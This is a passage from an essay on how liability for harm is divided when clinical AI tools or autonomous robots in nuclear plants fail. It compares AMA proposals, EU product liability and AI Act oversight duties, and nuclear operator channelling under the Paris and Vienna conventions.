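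In November the AMA followed the framework with a call for new laws (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). Some of what it called for was already in its 2019 policy. Together, the AMA's positions divide the responsibility as follows.

- Physicians answer for their own part in the patient's care. The AMA argues that they shouldn't have to stand between the software and the patient when so much of its development and deployment is outside their control. It wants federal and state laws to protect a physician from liability when an AI product injures a patient although she used it as intended.
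- Developers should have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. The 2019 policy goes further for autonomous systems, whose developers must accept liability for failures and misdiagnoses.
- Hospitals, health systems, insurers and technology vendors should be responsible for harmful errors when they require the use of a particular product. Under the 2019 policy, whoever imposes a system in a way that prevents others from reducing its risks takes on all the liability.

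The AMA gives two persuasive examples. A triage system may underestimate how ill a patient is without the attending doctor knowing that it made a judgement. Another system may recommend a plausible treatment based on an outdated diagnosis or incomplete laboratory results, and the doctor may be unable to check what information it used.

The words "as intended" weaken the proposed shield, because the maker writes the instructions. Suppose they require the radiologist to examine every scan independently and never to rely on the absence of a flag. If she misses a bleed that the software also failed to flag, the maker will argue that she can't have followed them, and she will lose the protection when she needs it. Makers already use this kind of wording to protect themselves. Bettelheim cites a wrongful death case from Alabama about a screening tool for heart abnormalities, in which the developer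 escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. A better shield would protect her if she took reasonable care with the information and time she had, although negligence law is already supposed to do that.

A maker can also pass on its losses by contract. Under an indemnification clause, the hospital or doctor who buys the software promises to repay the maker for damages that the maker has to pay. A court could find that the maker concealed a known fault and order it to compensate the family, and the hospital would then have to repay the maker. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the October framework targets these clauses. They make the buyer pay for mistakes that the maker could have prevented, which defeats the purpose of the AMA's rule. They are easier to defend when they cover only misuse by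 the buyer. A maker can't stop a hospital from running adult software on children's scans, and may reasonably want the hospital to bear that risk.

Doctors in Kentucky have raised a similar complaint about health insurers. KMA's *Artificial Intelligence Liability* (2026), a resolution for the August meeting of the Kentucky Medical Association, sought a legal ban on "hold harmless" clauses that put all the blame on a clinician who follows an insurer's mandatory algorithm. It also proposed that an insurer whose algorithm overrides a physician's judgement be held to the physician's standard of care. This is a stronger case for moving liability than most, because the insurer may have taken the decision away from the doctor.

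The AMA's quarrel with the state medical boards is partly about wording. Law360 quotes Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former AMA president, as saying that the Federation of State Medical Boards wanted the physician to be "solely liable" for harm from these tools, whereas the AMA favored shared liability. Under the boards' policy, the physician is "ultimately responsible", and the policy concerns professional discipline more than compensation. Ehrenfeld also claimed that federal rules on discrimination by algorithms make the physician solely liable. Those rules apply to hospitals as well as doctors. They require "reasonable efforts" to prevent such discrimination, as the AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* acknowledges.

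Not everyone on the AMA's panels wants to move responsibility away from physicians. Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion* quotes one panelist, Curtis, as saying that physicians using AI "are ultimately responsible for patient outcomes" and therefore need to know exactly what the tools can do. The AMA's official position also contains some tension. In June 2026 its delegates adopted policies under which AI should remain an assistive tool under physicians' oversight, but if doctors insist on supervising the software, they will find it harder to argue that they had no control over it. Physician oversight and shared responsibility are compatible only if doctors have the time, information and authority to supervise effectively, and the AMA can't get those from doctors.

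### Suing the maker

Product liability law, unlike negligence law, can make a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product without proof that anyone was careless. EU member states must apply the new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The previous directive, from 1985, still governs software that a hospital bought before then, unless someone later modifies it so substantially that it counts as a new product.

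Lawyers argued for years about whether software was a product under the 1985 directive. The new directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A maker can be liable for a defect it introduces in an update, or for failing to supply an update the product needed to stay safe. A hospital that substantially modifies the software outside the maker's control can itself become liable as a manufacturer.

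The patient still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the directive makes each difficult step easier. Suppose the family of the man who died sues the maker of the bleed-detection software in an EU country.

1. They present enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results for patients who had earlier brain surgery.
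2. If the maker doesn't disclose it, the court must presume that the software was defective. The same presumption applies if the software broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.
3. Once the family has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the death if this is the kind of harm such a defect typically causes.
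4. If the technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the family need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court must presume it.

The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, unless national law removes this defence.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability matters*, an article on how liability rules affect the use of medical AI, doubt that this definition works well for diagnosis. A program that overlooks a lesion may just perform badly, and one could argue that bad performance isn't a lack of safety. Their doubt seems too strong for bleed detection. When a product's purpose is to prevent damage, the directive tells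 courts to take account of any failure to fulfil that purpose, and a program that warns of bleeds is arguably as much a safety product as a smoke alarm. It is harder to say how many misses people should expect. If the maker openly and accurately advertised that its software finds 95% of bleeds, a single missed bleed would be weak evidence of a defect, while the concealed figure of 60% after surgery would be much stronger evidence.

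Under the directive, if a defect and the clinician's carelessness together caused the death, the maker can't reduce what it owes the family by blaming her. It may have to pay them in full and then seek a contribution from her or the hospital under national law. It also can't use a contract to limit its liability to the patient. But the directive doesn't by itself forbid a hospital from agreeing to reimburse the maker afterwards, so the AMA's objection to indemnification clauses would still have some force in Europe.

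Patients may still sue doctors and hospitals. Wei and colleagues cite a study that found only 547 product liability cases across 25 EU member states between 2000 and 2016. They blame the cost of litigation, which grows with the complexity of the technology. Hospitals are often easier to sue because they owe duties under contract, and in some countries a hospital that breaks its contract must prove it was diligent. The new presumptions narrow this difference, but the family will still need experts who can understand the maker's test results.

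American product claims can pay much better, but the law on medical software is less settled. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies which design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does, though the Alabama case points the other way. The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that federal law generally bars patients from bringing state-law claims over the design or labelling of a device that passed the Food and Drug Administration's most demanding review. Most diagnostic AI has come to market through easier routes, so the ruling often won't apply. Where it does, a law that also protected the doctor could leave the patient with nobody to sue except the hospital.

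### The AI Act's duties of oversight

The EU's AI Act deals more with preventing errors than with compensating for them. It treats many diagnostic systems as high-risk and divides the work of keeping them safe between the provider, usually the maker, and the deployer, the person or organisation that uses the system professionally. The deployer is normally the hospital that employs the radiologist, but a radiologist who runs her own practice is the deployer herself.

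Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its relevant capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, notice when something is going wrong, interpret the output correctly and decide not to use the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and suspend its use and tell the provider if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

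These duties address some of Lawton and colleagues' complaint. A hospital that gave an untrained doctor thirty seconds per scan and called her the human overseer would probably breach Article 26, because she would lack the support it requires. But the Act doesn't specify how much time is enough. Being aware of automation bias may also do little to reduce it, just as knowing about an optical illusion doesn't make it go away.

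The duties were due to take effect in August 2026 and August 2027, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it came into force in July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

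The delay also affects compensation. From December 2026 a patient can ask a court to presume that new software was defective because it broke a mandatory safety requirement. But until makers have to meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, the patient has to rely on existing medical device law, which wasn't written with automation bias in mind. In 2025 the European Commission also withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims about AI, so a patient who blames the hospital's poor oversight still depends on national negligence and contract law.

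### A model of the doctor who fears being sued

Sharing liability changes what doctors do as well as who pays. Wei and colleagues explore this with a simple model of a system they call the "Oracle", which gives a diagnosis without explanation. A doctor sees the diagnosis and agrees or disagrees, knowing only that the Oracle is right with probability *p*.

If she makes the correct decision, she faces no liability. If she disagrees with a correct Oracle, she bears the full liability, which costs her *L*. If she agrees with a wrong one, she can point out that the software reached the same conclusion and that its maker may be at fault. Her payoff is then *X*, which lies somewhere between −*L* (she bears everything) and 0 (the maker does). Her expected payoffs are:

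- if she agrees: (1 − *p*) × *X*
- if she disagrees: −*p* × *L*

The two are equal when *p* = *X* / (*X* − *L*), and agreeing is legally safer when *p* is higher. The table shows how this threshold falls with her share of the liability.

| Her share of the liability if she follows wrong advice | Agreeing is safer once the Oracle's chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
| All of it | 50% |
| Half | 33% |
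| A quarter | 20% |
| A tenth | 9% |
| None | 0% |

Any system that hospitals would consider buying is right more than half the time, so Wei and colleagues conclude that a doctor who cares only about her liability will always agree with it. They see this as a new form of defensive medicine, in which doctors make decisions to avoid lawsuits. Patients would then suffer all the Oracle's errors, including those a doctor could have caught. They contrast the Oracle with an imagined "AI Colleague", whose reasons the doctor can examine as she would another doctor's. They argue that this gives her back control, because she can use her expertise to judge whether its conclusions are sound.

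The payoffs are hypothetical, and the model leaves out a great deal, including doctors' concern for their patients. Negligence law excuses a doctor who takes care but wrongly disagrees with the software, whereas in the model she is fully liable. The two systems are also deliberately extreme. A real program's explanation may fail the veracity test that Winikoff and colleagues propose, and would then give the doctor false confidence instead of control.

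The most important omission is the doctor's own reading of the scan. Suppose the Oracle is right 90% of the time and a radiologist 95%, their errors are independent, and the only question is whether there is a bleed. When they disagree, exactly one is right. The Oracle is right and she is wrong in 4.5% of all cases (0.90 × 0.05), and the reverse happens in 9.5% (0.10 × 0.95), so the Oracle has only a 32% chance of being right when they disagree. If she would bear all the liability for following wrong advice, she should overrule it. If she would bear half, she should follow the Oracle only when its chance of being right is above 33%, so she should still overrule it, though narrowly. If she would bear a quarter, she is legally safer following advice she has good reason to think is wrong.

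Under a simple version of shared liability, moving the cost of wrong advice to the maker makes it legally safer for a doctor to follow that advice without thinking. The AMA's liability shield could have this effect, because it would protect a doctor who used a product as intended if it injured a patient. A radiologist who carefully overruled a correct flag would get no such protection, because the product worked correctly.

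Under the model, if a doctor had to pay the same amount for following wrong advice as for rejecting right advice, the threshold would be 50% whatever the amount, and she would do best by choosing the diagnosis she thought more likely. Lawmakers could therefore reduce her liability without encouraging blind agreement, provided they protected careful overruling as well as careful reliance. They would still need to make her liable for not looking at the scan, or she would have less reason to find out which diagnosis was more likely.

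Hospitals could also change the order of work. Wei and colleagues cite radiology research suggesting that people judge most independently when the software reads the scan after they have formed an opinion. They disagree with its output less often when it reads first or filters out scans it classifies as normal. Hospitals usually choose this order when they set up the software, which is another reason to give them some of the responsibility.

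### When nobody reviews the output

The case for holding the maker responsible is strongest when no clinician checks the diagnosis. In April 2018 the Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to screen adults with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness. A trained staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes. The software then either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year, without needing a specialist to interpret the photographs first.

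Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested the system at ten primary care sites in the trial that supported its authorisation. It detected 87% of the patients who had more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of those who didn't, sending the other 9% to a specialist unnecessarily. The company, now Digital Diagnostics, has accepted liability for the system's diagnostic errors when clinics use it properly, and carries malpractice insurance. Its founder, Michael Abràmoff, has argued that makers of autonomous diagnostic AI should generally do the same.

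It would be strange to blame the family doctor for one of these missed diagnoses. She may not be trained to read retinal photographs, and clinics use the system partly because eye specialists are scarce. But she still has to choose suitable patients, because the system is for people who don't already have a diagnosis of retinopathy. She should send a patient who has suddenly lost part of his sight to a specialist, whatever the software's result. She must also make sure that patients who need referrals get them, and explain that a negative result doesn't rule out other eye diseases such as glaucoma. The maker is responsible if the software misses the disease in good photographs, and the clinic is responsible if the software detects it but nobody arranges the appointment.

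This division is unusually clear because the task is narrow. The software is used to answer one question about one disease from photographs taken with a specified camera, and an expert can later check whether the answer was right. A maker can estimate how often it will be wrong and buy insurance accordingly. A maker would find it much harder to accept liability for a general assistant that advises on any patient with any complaint.

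In January 2026 Utah announced a trial in which software from the company Doctronic questions patients about their existing prescriptions and can renew many common medicines. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software could act without them. The trial excludes controlled drugs such as strong opioids. Tanner reports that Doctronic has obtained malpractice insurance and that Utah has considered shared liability. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, said at Newsweek's AI Health Summit that this might be a sign of more technology companies accepting some of the liability.

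Insurance makes it more likely that an injured patient will receive compensation. It also gives insurers a financial reason to examine how often the software makes mistakes. But an insurer generally pays only when its customer is legally liable, so insurance can't settle who should be liable.

Doctronic's software might renew a blood pressure medicine for a woman whose kidneys have begun to fail. If she told it about her kidney disease and it renewed the medicine anyway, Doctronic is the obvious party to sue. If her doctor had an abnormal blood test result for her and never told her, neither she nor the software could have taken it into account, and the doctor looks more responsible. The case is harder if the result was in a hospital database that Doctronic could have searched but didn't. The doctor who first prescribed the medicine still had to arrange monitoring, but she may have assumed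 that someone would check the results before renewing it.

Many doctors would rather not have this arrangement. A resolution put to the AMA in March 2026, which cites Doctronic, called for model legislation against using AI in place of a physician to prescribe or manage care. Hospitals are also worried. Anderson described a "standoff" with the leading AI companies over who will control autonomous agents and answer for them, and said that in most states the healthcare provider remains liable for now. The companies may accept liability for narrow tasks whose risks they can measure and leave hospitals with the rest. An expert in the hospital would then have to decide which tasks were safe to hand over, a role more like authorising a robot's entry, as an engineer does, than reading a scan, as a radiologist does.

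### Objections from accountability and from patients

Critics worry that if responsibility is shared, nobody will act on it. The argument over who should monitor software after hospitals start using it already shows signs of this. According to Bettelheim, hospitals generally want developers and vendors to do it, because the systems are so opaque. AdvaMed, the American trade group for device makers, opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. The maker often can't see what happened to the patients, and the hospital may not know that other hospitals are having the same problem. If each waits for the other, the radiologist may be the first to notice that the software has got worse.

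The best reply is to give each party specific duties before deciding who is to blame. For example, the hospital could be required to report missed bleeds within a month, and the maker to investigate them and warn its other customers. The radiologist would still have to read the scan. A court or regulator could then tell which party had failed in its duties. The AI Act does some of this by giving providers and deployers separate duties. A general statement that "all stakeholders share responsibility" seems less likely to help.

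Shared responsibility can also make it harder for patients to get compensation. A family that could once have sued the radiologist's employer may have to sue the hospital, the software company and perhaps an insurer, each with its own lawyers and experts. The usual legal answer is joint and several liability, which lets the family recover the full amount from any party responsible for the same harm. That party then recovers what it can from the others. This works well if at least one of them can pay. But many American states have restricted it, so a defendant may owe only its own share. The family must then collect from each defendant separately, and loses part of its compensation if one of them is bankrupt.

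This makes the order of the AMA's reforms important. Doctors and hospitals usually have malpractice insurance, but a young software company may have little insurance and few assets. If a state shielded doctors from liability before requiring makers to carry insurance, a family with a strong claim could be unable to collect because the company had already closed.

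## The view that the operating organisation answers, as in nuclear law

In the 1950s, governments faced the problem of the defendant who can't pay, as companies began planning nuclear power stations that no ordinary insurance policy could cover. They decided in advance who would pay for an accident. In much of the world, the operator of a nuclear plant, normally the licensee, must compensate the victims of a radiation release and hold insurance or other security for that purpose. The operator is liable even if an employee or the maker of a faulty part was to blame.

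Supporters of the third view would apply the same idea more widely. They think an organisation that runs a dangerous activity should answer for the people and machines it uses there. If a pipe robot caused a release, the plant's neighbours wouldn't have to find out whether the engineer, the robot's sensor or an old weld was at fault.

### Prime responsibility and channelled liability

The operator has a duty to prevent accidents and a separate liability to pay for them. The duty is the first of ten principles in *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006), published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), through which governments agree nuclear standards. The operator, as licensee, has the "prime responsibility for safety" throughout the life of a facility and can't delegate it. It must train its staff, write procedures and verify that equipment is well designed and made. Manufacturers,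 contractors and regulators have their own duties, but these don't reduce the licensee's. A licensee that buys a pipe robot has to satisfy itself that the robot suits the room, even if the manufacturer says it does.

Treaties make the operator liable for nuclear damage. The Paris Convention of 1960 covers much of western Europe, and the Vienna Convention of 1963 sets similar rules for many other countries. Lawyers call this channelling, because every claim for nuclear damage goes to the operator. IAEA's *Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage* defines the operator, and the state names it in advance under that definition, so victims know whom to claim against.

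The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020), the official commentary on the revised treaty, gives the reasons. Nuclear technology is so complex that victims would struggle to prove negligence, so they need only prove that the incident caused their harm. Even that can be difficult for someone who develops cancer fifteen years later. If victims could also sue suppliers, each supplier would need insurance against the same accident, and insurers can provide only limited cover. Channelling liability to the operator also avoids years of claims and counter-claims over who was at fault.

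An older government summary, *Vienna, Paris and Brussels Conventions*, lists war and some grave natural disasters as the main exceptions to the operator's liability. The revised Paris Convention, in force since 2022, keeps only the exceptions for armed conflict and insurrection, and requires states to make operators liable for at least €700 million. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear liability protocols ratified to strengthen compensation rights*, the state acts as insurer of last resort above the operator's limit.

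The United States belongs to neither convention. Its Price-Anderson Act of 1957 has a similar effect through what is often called economic channelling. Victims can sue a supplier, but the insurance that the plant's operator arranges pays for whoever is liable.

### What channelling leaves out

These rules apply only to nuclear damage, which requires a release of radiation. Most accidents a robot could cause in a plant would therefore fall under ordinary law. The table shows how the Paris rules would classify some of them.

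| What happens | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|
| The robot cracks a pipe and contaminates a neighbour's land | The licensee, without proof of fault |
| The robot crushes a technician's hand in a clean workshop | The technician's employer or its insurer, under workplace injury law, and perhaps the robot's maker |
| The robot damages the plant but nothing escapes | The licensee, which may be able to sue the maker under ordinary law |
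| A release contaminates a contractor's robot beyond recovery | The contractor, unless its contract provides otherwise |
| Someone drives the robot into the pipe to cause a release | The licensee pays the victims and can then recover the money from that person |

An employee who suffers radiation injury may claim under the convention, under a workers' compensation scheme or under both, depending on national law.

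Channelling protects the engineer as well as the supplier. If she carelessly authorises an entry that ends in a release, the neighbours can't sue her. The licensee can't recover its losses from her either, unless she meant to cause the damage or agreed to such a claim in a contract.

The protection covers only compensation. Regulators, prosecutors and professional bodies can still act against the licensee or its staff. In Britain, breaching a condition of a nuclear site licence is a criminal offence, as HSE's *Nuclear Site Licence Conditions* explains. In 2019 a court fined Sellafield Ltd, which runs the country's largest nuclear site, £380,000 under general safety law after an employee working on a glovebox suffered a wound contaminated with plutonium. The same law requires employees to take reasonable care of themselves and others, so prosecutors can also charge individual employees.

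### What falls to the individual engineer

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches 36 standard conditions to British site licences. ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) lists them, from marking the site boundary to decommissioning. Most require the licensee to make adequate arrangements, which ONR inspects, but don't prescribe a method.

Condition 23 requires a safety case for any operation that may affect safety. Condition 12, in ONR's current wording, allows only "suitably qualified and experienced persons" to perform duties that may affect safety. For some operations, the licensee must also appoint a duly authorised person to control and supervise the work. Condition 26 requires qualified people to be in control of any operation that may affect safety at all times. According to ONR's guide for inspectors, the purpose of Condition 26 is to keep the licensee in day-to-day control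 of activities on its site.

The licensee therefore meets its own duties partly through the engineer who sends in the pipe robot. She has to keep the work within the limits of the safety case and stop it if conditions change. She doesn't guarantee that the robot will work. If ONR tells the licensee that it considers a duly authorised person unfit, the licensee must stop that person acting in the role.

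The American system is closer to medicine in one respect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactor operators individually, after medical checks and examinations, and can suspend or revoke a licence. Only a licensed operator, or a trainee supervised by one, may work the controls that directly affect a reactor's power. A robot that measures pipe walls doesn't affect the reactor's power, so its supervisor doesn't need a licence. But if the robot worked equipment that could affect the power indirectly, a licensed operator would have to know about it and consent. That operator could lose their licence, as a doctor could, although the plant's licensee remains responsible for safety.

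### A laser cutter at Springfields

A deployment at the Springfields nuclear site in north-west England shows how these duties divide in practice. In 2017 a robot arm there used a laser to cut up contaminated metal in a sealed cell. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Supporting the Implementation of Robotics and Remote Systems in the Nuclear Back-End* (2025) contains separate accounts from the laboratory that installed the arm and the professor whose team wrote its software.

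The National Nuclear Laboratory, a government-owned research company, proposed the project. It won a public grant with several partners in 2013 and decided in 2016 to install the machine at its laboratory on the site. Rustam Stolkin, a robotics professor at the University of Birmingham, joined late and wrote the first version of the software with his team in two months. The robot scans an object with a camera, and the operator clicks where the cut should start and end. The software then plans a path that keeps the laser about a centimetre from the surface.

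The laboratory's own staff assessed the risks. They compared laser cutting with other methods, ran trials without radioactive material and held two structured reviews of what could go wrong. Their concerns included fire, harmful fumes and clogged air filters. They then wrote a safety case. Stolkin says the project could treat the software as a black box because the equipment around it limited the damage it could do. The cell's concrete walls were stronger than the arm. The laser could cut concrete, but slowly enough for the operator to stop it in time.

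Authorisation is harder to trace. The laboratory is a tenant at Springfields, and another company, Springfields Fuels, holds the site licence. Under the licence conditions, the licensee's arrangements determine who approves such a project and when ONR must agree. The laboratory's managers and nuclear engineers dealt with ONR, and Stolkin never spoke to it. He was surprised at how easily the project passed, and isn't sure the regulators understood how much the robot planned for itself. Any misunderstanding may not have mattered at Springfields, since a concrete wall stops an arm whether a person or a program is steering it, but it would matter a great deal for a robot working beside a live pipe.

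During a cut, the operator supervised from a workstation with video and thermal images and had to hold a switch that stopped the robot when released. The 2017 software showed the planned line of the cut but not how the whole arm would move. A version the team demonstrated in 2022 first plays the entire movement on a virtual robot, and the operator can then approve or reject the movement.

Licensees must also keep records, and ONR tells its inspectors to check that they preserve for thirty years the documents and records that the licence conditions require. The licensee's procedures identify these records. After an accident, investigators would want the scan, the planned path and the operator's approval, which together could show whether she had approved a bad plan or the robot had departed from a good one. If the licensee had kept only a note of the time and the result, she would be unable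 to prove which had happened.

A simpler robot at Sellafield, which follows a fixed path to unbolt the lids of waste boxes and bolt them back on, depends more heavily on its operator. The safety case gives the robot no safety function and relies on the operator to confirm that it has done the job. Sellafield's engineers expect little direct radiological harm if both the robot and the operator fail. But if a badly closed box were found in a store years later, the licensee would answer to ONR, and its managers would presumably first ask who had confirmed that the lid was properly closed.

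### How regulators treat autonomy

In April 2019 six people from ONR joined plant operators, suppliers and academics in Manchester to discuss what would have to change as robots became more autonomous. Luckcuck (2019), in *Workshop Report*, describes the four systems they considered:

- paired arms for maintaining a fusion reactor, in which one arm copies the movements of another that the operator moves by hand
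- the Springfields laser cutter
- a Sellafield laser cutter that scans waste, plans the cuts and drops the pieces into a drum
- a remote-controlled arm for handling radioactive material inside a sealed glovebox at the Atomic Weapons Establishment.

Four groups each examined one system, and Luckcuck reports their conclusions together. The groups first looked at the machines as they were. Many of the hazards were familiar, since a person can also make a bad cut or drop something, and existing safety measures offered a starting point. But engineers designed gloveboxes and cells with human strength in mind, and a robot arm can break through a barrier that a worker couldn't. If a robot breaks down, people may also have to go back into the room it was supposed to keep them out of.

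The groups then imagined the machines making their own decisions. Some participants thought full autonomy might simplify a safety case, because a robot doesn't get tired or skip steps. The groups still wanted remote control as a backup and an automatic way to cut the power. They also found that most operators made no safety claims for software and assumed it would fail. Luckcuck thinks this attitude has to change as software makes more decisions. He also describes a stand-off in which people believed that operators didn't want autonomy and that ONR wouldn't readily permit it.

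Luckcuck later worked on principles for such systems with Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and partners at ONR. Fisher, Dennis and Luckcuck (2022) explain in *Can we use autonomous robotic systems in hazardous environments?* that strong mathematical checks may be impossible for low-level tasks such as recognising an image, but they consider such checks essential for high-level choices. For the pipe robot, this would mean that engineers might only be able to test how well it recognises a clamp, but should be able to prove that it never opens one without permission.

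In September 2024 the British, American and Canadian regulators published joint advice, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which creates no new legal requirements. The regulators advise developers to consider both how much harm a failure could do and how much autonomy the AI has. They see no established way to calculate how likely an AI component is to fail, so they favour designs in which the plant stays safe if the component fails. The Springfields engineers had done something similar with concrete.

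The NRC had already proposed a scale of AI autonomy in its strategic plan of 2023. Applied to the pipe robot, it would look roughly like this:

| Level | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People, without AI | The engineer steers the robot throughout |
| 1, insight | People, with help from AI that doesn't affect plant safety | AI schedules the robot's servicing |
| 2, collaboration | People, after checking AI's recommendations | AI suggests where to clamp, and the engineer places the clamp |
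| 3, operation | AI, under human supervision | The robot chooses the spot and clamps it while she watches |
| 4, fully autonomous | AI, without relying on people | The robot finds and clamps leaks by itself |

The Springfields cutter fits between two levels. A person approves its plan, as at level 2, and then supervises while the machine carries it out, as at level 3.

Such scales are most useful for assigning responsibility when they also state what the person has to do. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) does this. Under "partial autonomy" the operator must watch constantly and be ready to step in at once, while under "conditional autonomy" she may look away until the system alerts her. An engineer who was checking her email when the robot hit the pipe broke her duty in the first case but did nothing wrong in the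 second.

In *Cybersecurity Considerations of Autonomy in Nuclear Facilities*, Kim, Lawson-Jenkins and other NRC staff say the licensee must define in advance when the operator gives consent and which situations require a person to intervene. They imagine a patrol robot that comes across an unlocked cabinet of critical computer equipment. At one level of autonomy, staff watching its camera notice the cabinet and interrupt the patrol. At a higher level, the robot detects the cabinet, highlights the image and hands over control. At the highest, it stops by itself to gather more pictures. At each level, the robot may lock the cabinet but must never touch the equipment inside.

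The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's September 2025 robotics report recommends talking to regulators early and making only modest safety claims for a new robot. It also describes an ONR "sandbox", in which companies and academics can discuss possible uses of AI with the regulator before applying for permission. ONR says its formal decisions remain as strict as before.

### Why one organisation should answer

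Victims are the most obvious beneficiaries of channelling. In 1999 workers at a fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, poured too much enriched uranium into a tank and set off a chain reaction that killed two of them. Japan's channelling law made the plant's owner, JCO, liable, and it settled about 7,000 claims for some 15 billion yen. Its insurance covered only a small part of that, and its parent company provided most of the rest. After the Fukushima accident of 2011 the operator, TEPCO, paid more than 10 trillion yen, but only because the state advanced the money. In both cases victims knew whom to claim from because of channelling, but they were paid because the operator had a richer backer.

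The licensee can also do more than anyone else to reduce the risk. It can choose another robot, strengthen the cell or postpone the job, whereas the engineer on shift can only refuse or stop the entry. The robot's maker usually knows too little about the room where it will work. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's robotics report, approving a robot for general nuclear use is difficult because a failure that is harmless in one place may be serious in another.

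Supporters also expect staff to report mistakes more openly if nobody can sue them. The IAEA requires organisations to collect and analyse near misses, which would include a robot that stopped two centimetres short of a pipe. The argument is plausible, but channelling probably does little to encourage reporting, because an engineer who keeps quiet is more likely to fear losing her job than being sued by the neighbours. American rules that forbid nuclear employers from punishing people who raise safety concerns address that fear more directly.

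### Distance, suppliers and blame

One objection to holding the company responsible is that it is far removed from the person holding the stop switch. Another is that the state owns some licensees, including Sellafield Ltd, so a fine mostly moves public money between accounts. Defenders of the view usually reply that a regulator can halt the work, which managers may fear more than a fine, and that the licence conditions extend the company's duty to particular people.

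The licensee's limited understanding of the software is a harder problem. ONR expects a licensee to be an "intelligent customer", able to specify, supervise and review what it buys. But according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's report, licensees' staff and regulators will typically find the software of autonomous robots impenetrable. Stolkin thinks it takes an experienced robotics researcher to install his system, let alone fully understand it. The licensee then answers for a machine it can't inspect, much as the radiologist does.

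Unlike the clinician, the licensee can build something around the machine that makes its mistakes harmless. This worked at Springfields, but even simple barriers have gaps. The report describes a glovebox arm that is programmed to stay clear of the window but can still reach it by picking up a long tool. A robot that has to touch a pipe to do its job can't be walled off from it, so the licensee needs evidence about the software itself.

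Channelling may also make suppliers careless, since it shields them from claims by both the victims and the operator. Japanese courts rejected a claim against the companies that had supplied the Fukushima reactors. The Paris Convention allows operators to write a right of recovery into their contracts, but a powerful supplier may refuse to sign. India tried to address this in 2010 with a law that let operators recover money from suppliers of defective equipment. Foreign reactor makers largely stayed away, and in December 2025 India replaced it with a law that lacks this right. Regulators can also put pressure on suppliers without using liability. American rules require firms that supply safety-related parts to report serious defects to the NRC, though many robots wouldn't count as such parts.

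Staff can still be blamed under this arrangement. After Tokaimura, a Japanese court convicted six JCO employees of negligence and gave them suspended sentences. One was the crew's supervisor, who had received a dangerous dose. The company had approved shortcuts that broke the rules and had given the crew little training about chain reactions. In 2002, inspectors found that acid had eaten a deep hole in the reactor lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The company agreed to pay $28 million to settle a criminal case, and juries convicted two of its engineers of misleading the NRC about earlier inspections.

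Davis-Besse is a poor argument against the system, because liability rules shouldn't protect people who mislead a regulator. Tokaimura is a better argument, because the company paid the neighbours, pleaded guilty and was fined, but a man who had followed its methods was still convicted. Making the organisation liable for compensation doesn't prevent such a conviction. A prosecutor or court would also have to consider what the organisation had taught the worker and told him to do.

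### Would it work in a hospital?

American reformers proposed something similar for medicine long before diagnostic AI. Under enterprise liability, patients claim against the hospital or health plan instead of the individual doctor. President Clinton's health reform team considered the idea in 1993 but dropped it after doctors' organisations and others opposed it. Kenneth Abraham and Paul Weiler made the case for hospital liability in the *Harvard Law Review* the following year.

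Nicholson Price and Glenn Cohen apply the idea to AI in *Locating Liability for Medical AI* (2024). They point out that the same software can perform well in one hospital and badly in another, because patients, scanners and working habits differ. The hospital can discover this more easily than the maker or the radiologist, so Price and Cohen would make the hospital broadly liable for negligent injuries within its system.

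It would be easy to make the operating organisation pay compensation, and England's health service already does. Patients of the US government's hospitals for military veterans likewise sue the government. But patients in both systems still have to prove negligence, as they would under Price and Cohen's proposal, whereas victims of nuclear accidents don't.

If patients didn't have to prove fault, hospitals would have a strong incentive to find ways of using the software that reduce harmful misses. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 patients with brain bleeds, radiologists missed 100 bleeds on their own, but only 55 if they deferred to the software for patients who hadn't had brain surgery. A hospital that had to pay for every miss that caused harm would save money by finding and adopting that policy. Courts wouldn't have to decide whether a reasonable radiologist would have deferred.

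Families would still have to prove causation, much as they do now. This is difficult because patients are usually ill before they are scanned, whereas people living near a nuclear plant don't usually have radiation sickness before an accident. New Zealand compensates treatment injuries through a public scheme without proof of fault, but it still has to decide whether the treatment or the disease caused the harm.

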